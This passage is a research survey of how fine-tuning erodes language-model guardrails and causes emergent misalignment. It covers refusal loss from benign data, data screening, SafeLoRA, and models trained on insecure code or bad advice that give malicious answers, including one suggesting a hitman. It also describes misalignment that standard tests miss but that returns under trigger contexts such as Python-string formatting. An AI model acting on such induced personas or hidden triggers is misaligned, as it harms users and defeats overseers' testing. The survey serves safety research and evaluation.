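*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models as the controller of a simulated robot that looks after patients. The robot has 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

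The researchers compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. The medical model had a lower violation rate in seven of the pairs. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. The UltraMedical models had lower rates than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher rates than their counterparts. MedGemma's rate was higher than Gemma's at 4 billion parameters and lower at 27 billion.

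Other tests of medical models are just as mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compares two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they started from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 in the smaller pair and from 6.40 to 4.85 in the larger. But Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, found weakened safety in models specialised for code and mathematics but not in MedGemma 1.5 4B. This doesn't contradict the robot study's result, because that study used an older version of the 4B model and a different test.

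### Learning rates and kinds of data

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion of earlier research that fine-tuning a model for a well-defined task is unlikely to make it harmful by accident. They used LoRA to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven tasks, including medical exam questions, school mathematics, code and translation, at learning rates of 2×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁴.

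The higher learning rate did substantially more damage to all three models' guardrails on most of the tasks. It also usually improved accuracy, so a developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy alone will tend to choose the more dangerous setting. Paramkusham used the same high rate, so it is not an unusual choice. The starting model mattered as well. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 65.5 per cent of the requests in one test before any fine-tuning, and it got substantially worse even at the lower rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier research had used cautious learning rates and models with stronger guardrails.

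Whether fine-tuning weakens refusal also depends on the kind of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared three instruction datasets with two narrow tasks. They used LoRA to train seven models three times on each dataset, and counted refusal as weakened when the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among the general instruction datasets, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs and Dolly in 18. Coding instructions weakened it in 15. School mathematics did so in three runs, all with the same OLMo 2 model, and medical exam questions in none.

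A legal publisher's data could train a model on a narrow task, such as choosing the holding of a case, or on one much more like those in Alpaca, such as drafting whatever letter a client asks for.

### Has the model forgotten what is harmful?

The simplest explanation is forgetting, meaning that the training has erased the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the original models to separate the two kinds of request, then applying the same probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions, 84 of which had weakened refusals. Retraining the probes on each version would have shown only that the information was still there in some form.

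The old probes, applied at the last token of the request, distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. Given one of each, they scored the harmful request higher at least 99.8 per cent of the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests.

The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed markers that prompt the model to begin its answer. There, the distance between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to their spread, fell to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87 per cent in the others. The scores for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and they had moved most for the requests that the model went on to answer.

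So these models had kept the distinction but become less likely to act on it. Jain and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning changed small models only slightly and left their old abilities in place.

### Do the task and the guardrail share weights?

A second explanation, which researchers call gradient conflict, is that some training examples shift the weights that produce refusals in the opposite direction from safety training. If this were the only cause, a developer could avoid the damage by leaving those examples out.

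Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, which gave unsafe answers to 6.2 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the rate to 76.2 per cent. When they used the 100 examples with the least conflict instead, the rate was still 52.7 per cent, or 66.7 per cent with a second measure of conflict. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse, but fine-tuning on low-conflict examples still causes damage.

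Their explanation is that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights of the last layers, which turn the recognition of harm into a refusal. Almost any training may disturb these directions. They measured sensitivity by how much a small change in the weights changes the probability of the correct answer. After fine-tuning, sensitivity in one part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

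They also copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the last layer's state almost completely determines the next token.

The full fine-tuning in this experiment was also very harsh, as the scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, show.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca | Unsafe answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
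|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 |

MMLU has four options per question, so a score of 28.0 is close to guessing, and nobody would release such a model. The model in the last row matters more in practice because its knowledge-test score still looks normal, but it gives unsafe answers to nearly half of the harmful requests.

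In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3 8B while training it on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily in a direction known to make the model less safe. Most of the movement came early, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. A developer who tested this model partway through training and found little harm could have badly underestimated the harm at the end.

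### Examples that push towards compliance

Nearly every example in an ordinary instruction dataset pairs a request with a helpful answer, so training on thousands of them may make a model more compliant. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the DataRx group, pursues this idea. It computes a compliance direction by subtracting the model's average internal state for refusals from its average state for harmful answers to the same requests. It then scores each harmless training example by how far the example would push the model in that direction.

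To test the score, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples from one end of the ranking or the other. For Llama 3.1 8B and Dolly, the results on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests, were as follows:

| Training examples | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.0 |
| 1,000 with the lowest scores | 3.3 |
| 1,000 at random | 21.5 |
| 1,000 with the highest scores | 84.8 |

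This is the best evidence for any of the three explanations, because changing the training data changed the damage. However, the riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, so the score may partly measure style, which could account for some of the effect.

### Unsafe, or merely incoherent?

All these percentages depend on what a test counts as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that many experiments choose training settings arbitrarily and never check whether the resulting model performs well, whereas a real developer would keep the version that performs best on the task. They therefore trained four models on tasks with checkable answers for up to five passes over the data, kept the most accurate version of each, and tested those versions on 1,840 harmful requests.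 The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, classified as harmful.

| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science reasoning | ARC (multiple choice) | BoolQ (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

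The two big increases are on ARC, where the right answer is a single letter. The Qwen models learned this format so well that they also answered many harmful requests with a single letter, which Llama Guard often classified as unsafe even though it gave the person asking no help.

Without those two results, the largest increase is 7.7 points, in the smallest model. Qwen3 4B became much safer on three tasks. Harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two and then fell again. Results also depended on the test used. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another.

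This objection weakens part of the case in *DataRx*, which trained for a single pass, used the same judge and included several multiple-choice tasks. Its mathematics result is harder to dismiss because the answers in that task are worked solutions. After training on mathematics at the higher rate, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 31.0 per cent of harmful requests.

The objection may also explain why two studies disagree about the effect of training on medical exam questions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused only 62 to 67 per cent of harmful requests after this training, while in Cao and colleagues' experiment the same model complied with at most 1.4 per cent. The training settings differ, but a one-letter answer would also be scored differently, as a failure to refuse in the first study but not as compliance in the second.

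The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70 per cent of harmful requests after legal training. The corrected figure is 10 per cent. The scoring program had missed refusals because it searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, while the model used a curly one.

Even after these corrections, general instruction data weakens guardrails. Cao and colleagues labelled incoherent answers separately, and their two judges agreed on whether the model had complied in 98.7 per cent of the LoRA models' answers. Median compliance still rose by 22 points after training on Alpaca or Dolly. For narrow tasks, the evidence now suggests that guardrails weaken slightly in most models and seriously in a few.

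### Mixing in safety examples

The easiest remedy is to add examples of refusals to the training data, as Bianchi and colleagues did with base models. Very few examples can be enough. Guo and colleagues weakened their models' guardrails by training them on 100 Alpaca examples, then trained them on ten safety examples, which reduced unsafe answers to zero. For models trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This fits the finding that the models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

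But Qi, Zeng and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset reduced the share of highly harmful answers from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and using 1,000 did not reduce it further.

In *DataRx*, the remedy sometimes made things worse. The researchers added one safety example for every 100 task examples, from either of two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. These are the average percentages of unsafe answers over the seven tasks:

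| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, at random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, at random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, refusals balanced by type of harm | 6.0 | 5.7 | 32.9 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

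Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. Paramkusham found a similar problem in Anthropic's public preference data, which has "safety" in its description but can evidently teach compliance, because most of the preferred answers are helpful replies rather than refusals. Training Gemma 2 2B on those answers alone raised its rate of failing to refuse from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent. Mixing them into the domain data raised the rate by almost 10 percentage points on average in the two models with working guardrails, but the rate varied widely between runs. Three runs of one setting gave 2, 15 and 70 per cent.

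DataRx keeps only refusals of harmful requests and then looks for those that would teach the model something new. It averages the model's internal states over 100 refusals to get a centre $C_r$, and over 100 harmful answers to get a centre $C_c$. For a request and answer $d$ with internal state $h(d)$, the refusal score is

$$s(d) = \cos\big(h(d), C_r\big) - \cos\big(h(d), C_c\big)$$

averaged over all layers. The cosine is close to 1 when two states point the same way. DataRx ranks each candidate by the score of its model refusal minus the score of the answer that the model itself gives. If the refusal scores 0.30 and the model's own answer scores −0.20, the gap is 0.50 and the example is useful. If the model already refuses and scores 0.25, the gap is 0.05 and the example adds little.

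Much of the improvement on BeaverTails comes from keeping only refusals, which any developer can do without the scoring. The scoring then halves the rate for Llama 3 8B, but it requires the model to answer every candidate request. Task accuracy generally stayed within about 2 points, but safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests.

Preference training can fail too, by having no effect. Paramkusham followed the domain training with DPO on 5,000 pairs, but the loss stayed at about 0.693 throughout, so the model had learned no preference.

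### Screening the training data

DataShield works on the other half of the mixture, by removing the harmless examples that do the most damage. The score for a request is

$$\mathrm{CSS} = \big(\bar{h}(y') - \bar{h}(y)\big)\cdot v$$

where $v$ is the compliance direction, $y'$ is the answer in the training data, $y$ is the answer the model would have given, and $\bar{h}$ is the average internal state over an answer. To save time, the software estimates the second term from the last token of the request, so it doesn't have to generate any answers.

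An ordinary toxicity filter can't catch the training examples that weaken guardrails here, because they contain nothing toxic. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 55.3 per cent of the DirectHarm4 requests after training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard had rated safest.

Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the riskiest fifth and trained on the rest. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on DirectHarm4.

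| Model | Original | Alpaca, all | Alpaca, screened | Dolly, all | Dolly, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 23.8 | 14.3 | 79.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0 | 61.8 | 32.5 | 80.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5 | 61.8 | 26.8 | 78.5 | 51.3 |

Screening helped every time, but after fine-tuning on Dolly all three models were still far less safe than before. Removing a fifth of the data leaves 8,000 examples, and many small shifts towards compliance can add up. A stricter filter would remove more of the riskiest examples, but these are often long answers to open questions, which may be exactly what a publisher wants its model to learn to write.

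### Projecting the update onto a safety subspace

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, edits the weights after training and doesn't change the data. It subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the instruction-tuned version and treats the difference as the directions responsible for safety. It projects each layer's LoRA update onto those directions and replaces the update with the projection if the two are too dissimilar.

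Suppose a layer had only two weights and the safety direction ran along the first. An update of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0), and the cosine between them is 0.6. SafeLoRA would keep this update if the threshold were 0.5, but at 0.7 it would replace the update with (3, 0), losing whatever the second component contributed to the task. At that threshold, an update of (−3, 4) would become (−3, 0), which points directly away from the safety direction, so projection doesn't guarantee a safer model.

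The method needs no extra data or training, but it does need the weights of both the base and the instruction-tuned model, and developers don't always publish the first. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate LoRA and SafeLoRA versions of their models. Their results for mathematics and science include these:

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful, original | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, SafeLoRA |
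|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 68.5 | 67.8 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1 | 69.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, science | 55.4 | 47.4 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 76.8 | 81.6 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7 | 75.9 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 9.7 |

SafeLoRA offered a good trade-off between safety and accuracy on mathematics. On science, it reduced accuracy in all three models and made two of them more harmful than ordinary LoRA had, so a developer can't assume that it restores the guardrails.

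### Repairs at the moment of answering

A developer who can't retrain the model can still adjust its internal states while it generates an answer. Gan and colleagues take a safety direction from a well-behaved general model, translate it to fit the specialised model's internal states and add it during the first part of the answer. This improved safety scores by up to 22.2 per cent over earlier methods and preserved the specialised skill. They use a second model because they assume that fine-tuning has damaged the specialised model's representation of safety. Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that this representation may often be intact, in which case the second model might be unnecessary.

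Telling the model to behave responsibly is less effective. When Nakao and Takemoto used the prompt to remind the 17 models with the highest violation rates to be responsible, their average rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B also refused 96.3 per cent of harmless instructions, up from 7.0 per cent, which would make the robot useless.

### Retesting after every fine-tune

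None of these remedies is reliable enough to replace testing the finished model. The test has to cover the exact weights the organisation will release, because two runs with the same data and settings can differ. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during a run, changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

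The number of test requests also matters. If a model gives unsafe answers to 5 per cent of requests, a test with 200 requests has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect most of the changes in Paramkusham's table. With 2,000 requests, the margin is about 1 point.

Someone should also read a sample of the answers, which would have exposed the single letters and the curly apostrophes. For models that produce only short answers, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety requests in the format of the task, so a model trained on multiple-choice questions is tested on harmful multiple-choice questions. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything will get a perfect score.

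Such a test costs little compared with the fine-tuning itself, and the organisation that does the fine-tuning has to run it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues argued that a company adapting a model to tutor schoolchildren, for example, must invest as much in safety as the original developer did. They also noted that, under the law in 2023, it was unclear whether anyone would be liable if such a company accidentally removed a safeguard and someone was harmed.

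## When faulty domain data changes behaviour everywhere

Faulty domain data can make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions on unrelated subjects. This differs from the effect of harmless domain data, which can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call the effect of faulty data emergent misalignment. They first described it in a preprint in February 2025 and published a longer study in Nature in January 2026. The answers can be malicious as well as untrue, so the problem goes beyond the wrong answers that a model may give after learning new facts.

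### Insecure code and the control sets

The original training set contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning to the user. After fine-tuning on this set, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended.

The fine-tuned model also gave some surprising answers to eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how the user could make a quick buck. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one answer suggested hiring a hitman. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. In the usual scoring, an answer is misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never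 did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class about security. Neither set led to similar behaviour. The teaching set is the more informative control because its answers are the same ones that caused the behaviour in the original experiment. Supplying a flaw on request doesn't imply bad faith, as hiding one from the user does. The researchers infer that the apparent intent matters more than the content.

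They also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied but showed no broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models typically kept refusing such requests. A publisher that tests only refusals after fine-tuning could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found misaligned answers in the teaching control too, when they wrapped the eight questions in text that resembled the teaching requests. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching set then gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Including a good reason for the flaws in the training data reduces the effect but may not remove it.

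### Bad advice in medicine, finance and law

Few publishers would train a model on insecure code, but Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used data closer to professional work: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that misalignment reached 40 per cent in these experiments, which covered models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The rate rose with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, add that a model with 14 billion weights could reach 40 per cent misalignment while 99 per cent of its answers stayed coherent, so the training had not simply broken it.

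Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also report misalignment rates for law in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They trained four models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice. The dataset's creators had already removed anything overtly dangerous. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the same eight questions.

| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
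|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

Good advice on the same subjects never produced a rate above 0.5 per cent.

Larger models seem to be more susceptible. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion weights. Insecure code consistently affected only two, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion weights). Reckless medical advice affected all 12, and the larger models more strongly, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and damage. Some of the medical effect may reflect overlap between the training data and the test, because a test about harm and safety resembles bad medical advice more than it resembles code. Still, a publisher that starts from a model as large as Thomson's can't assume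 it will resist insecure code as the small models did.

### How far to trust the rates

The eight questions are a weak test because, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out, the original team chose them after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent instead of 20. Schreiber and Goldstein then wrote their own test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the writer would do to someone who betrayed them. On this test, GPT-4o trained on insecure code still became more misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points.

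Another doubt is that the rate shifts substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. In reply, Vetter and colleagues cite an experiment in which two people agreed with the original judge 91 and 93 per cent of the time. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), a study of a related effect, reports that moving the threshold changed the rates but not the difference between models before and after fine-tuning.

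Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless but odd preferences, either aesthetic or scatological. The standard test rated 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the coherent answers misaligned, about as many as in some experiments with malicious data. They conclude that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment too. But at such low rates, the test may not distinguish odd answers from malicious ones. Either way, a result of 5 per cent is weak evidence that a model has turned malicious, and much weaker than a result of 35 per cent.

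*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) answers these doubts most thoroughly, with a better test that uses 3,202 questions and two judges from different companies. The test scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and leaves out questions from the field of the training data. It also measures loss of ability, which a judge can mistake for malice. Twelve of the 13 faulty datasets have a harmless version with the same requests, and models trained on those versions score near zero. The effect is therefore real, but a single rate describes it badly, because two models with the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

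### A character the model already knew

The leading explanation is that pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, some of them reckless or cruel, and that faulty data strengthens one of these characters instead of teaching an isolated mistake. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a model's answers come from a careful adviser with probability 0.99 and from a reckless one with probability 0.01. The careful adviser gives a faulty answer one time in a hundred, the reckless one every second time. By Bayes' rule, an answer $y$ in the training data changes the odds between them as follows:

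$$\frac{P(\text{reckless}\mid y)}{P(\text{careful}\mid y)} = \frac{P(\text{reckless})}{P(\text{careful})}\times\frac{p(y\mid \text{reckless})}{p(y\mid \text{careful})}$$

Each faulty answer multiplies the odds of the reckless adviser by 50, so its probability rises to 0.34 after one faulty answer and 0.96 after two. A good answer roughly halves the odds, so about six cancel one faulty answer. If the user has asked for the flaw, both advisers would supply it, so the odds don't change. Real training is far more gradual, but the calculation fits the result of the teaching control and suggests why good data might dilute the effect.

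Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models, then added each one to the original model's internal state to see its effect. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

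The same team also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. Rewards carry so little information that they seem unlikely to teach a whole character from nothing. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

Anthropic's work on persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result more directly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The software then computes a direction $v$ for the trait by taking the difference between average internal states, much as DataShield does for compliance. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's internal state strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Developers can also track how far a model has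 moved along $v$. Betley and colleagues report that these vectors influence emergent misalignment whether developers apply them during training or afterwards.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the OpenAI analysis on their four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, more often than training on any of the bad advice had. In the three models where they also tested randomly chosen features, those features had almost no effect, which rules out that just any disturbance would produce misaligned answers.

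*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training erodes the alignment a model already had. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since the models that began best aligned lost the most alignment. However, emergent misalignment also occurs in a base model and in a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training. Erosion of safety training can't explain those cases, though it may contribute to misalignment in others.

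### How little good data reversed it

If the training mainly strengthened a character the model already had, a little more training should weaken it again. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent. Roughly the same amount of correct but unrelated health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. On a broader test, some kinds of bad behaviour remained slightly above their original level.

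Two studies from 2026 make this repair look less complete. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training it on risky financial advice. Training it on just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the problem, and the model resisted becoming misaligned again when retrained on the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the resistance disappeared, so the model had probably responded in part to a change of style.

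Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The model then passed the standard test, which detected almost no misalignment. But when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, as if they were code, it still gave misaligned answers, though only 0.41 per cent of the time.

Prevention may also be possible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, and that stopping training before the misalignment appeared preserved an average of 93 per cent of the skill. Because that skill is harmful, the figure doesn't show how much useful learning a firm would keep. With medical advice, stopping early never both avoided misalignment and kept 90 per cent of the skill. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default removed about three-quarters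 of the misalignment.

### What share of the data has to be faulty?

A firm's records are rarely all wrong, so Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and faulty examples, with 6,000 examples in each mixture. Misalignment appeared when 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, but it took only 25 per cent when the faulty examples were subtly wrong health advice. Activation of the toxic persona feature had already risen when 5 per cent of the examples were faulty, although the model's answers still looked normal.

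Other experiments suggest a higher threshold for bad advice. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary conversation, and only one showed a significant effect, at 18 per cent. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on finance, health and legal data and saw a noticeable moral decline only when more than 75 per cent of the examples were wrong. Their conclusions about smaller shares contradict each other, so the paper is poor evidence for a safe limit.

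All these thresholds come from tests with ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with good conversation, then tested each model twice, once normally and once with the instruction to answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure share of data | Ordinary prompt | Coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
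| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Some misalignment appeared under the coding prompt even when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure. The good data had taught the models to limit bad behaviour to certain contexts more than it had taught them to avoid it.

The same happened when the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A firm's errors may also cluster, for example in one department's letters. A test of the finished model should include harmless questions in the style of those letters.

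### Do the errors have to look deliberate?

Errors in the training data don't have to be obvious to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues wrote two faulty versions of their advice in each field, one cartoonishly wrong and the other technical and plausible. The plausible errors caused slightly more misalignment, so a quick read of the data would miss the more harmful kind.

But the researchers produced both versions by telling a model to be wrong, and honest mistakes seem to have a different effect. The OpenAI team also trained GPT-4o on errors people had made, including vulnerable code from public repositories and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Once they excluded models that had become incoherent, misalignment stayed below 1 per cent. In the calculation with two advisers, the careful adviser might also make an honest mistake, so seeing one changes the odds much less.

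Vetter and colleagues found a similar gap with nastier material, using web pages that strongly activated the misaligned features, many of them about villains and domination. Models trained on lightly edited versions of these pages gave misaligned answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, and the model with that rate was incoherent nearly a third of the time. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same pages produced a rate of up to 10.4 per cent, with far less incoherence. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of GPT-4o mini's phrasing. The result matters to a publisher that has a language model rewrite its documents, as Thomson's developers did, because rewriting could turn scattered human errors into data that causes misalignment.

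Broad misalignment looks unlikely if a firm's records are mostly right and its mistakes are honest. The more common danger is that the model gives wrong answers within the firm's own field. The risk of broad misalignment grows if a large part of the data contains the same kind of harmful error, or if a model generated the answers under a bad instruction.

### Checking the records before training

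In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such data can be spotted in advance. They fine-tuned 17 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6 27B. Besides artificial sets of bad answers, they used two real collections of training conversations and replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of each with faulty examples. A forecaster had to predict whether fine-tuning would increase a particular fault, such as deception, by more than harmless training does.

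Leading language models did no better than chance when they just read a sample of the data. On a test where half the cases were positive, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent. A more elaborate method reached 69.7 per cent by using one model to search the whole dataset for harmful patterns and another to rate how consistent they are. A statistical formula then combines the ratings with how often each fault usually appears and how prone the starting model is to it.

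The researchers also used these ratings to remove suspicious examples from one of the real collections. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on multiple-choice questions about behaviour, but showed little advantage in open conversation. For now, a firm can at best use this kind of screening to find records worth checking again.

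## Putting guardrails into the pretraining data

A firm can screen its own records before fine-tuning, but its starting model has already learned from trillions of tokens that the firm never saw. Some researchers think guardrails are better placed in this pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that "alignment is not unlearning". Fine-tuning tends to hide an ability rather than remove it, as Jain and colleagues found with their "wrappers", so later training can bring it back, which isn't possible if the model never learned it.

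Testing this is expensive, because each change to the data requires pretraining another model. The experiments therefore used small models.

### Leaving out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their software searches every document for terms on a blocklist. About 92 per cent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier can then use context to select which of the others to remove. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

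The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on all the data. For another, a strong filter removed every document with two blocked terms, without using the classifier. A weaker filter used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens only. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

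Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the public multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

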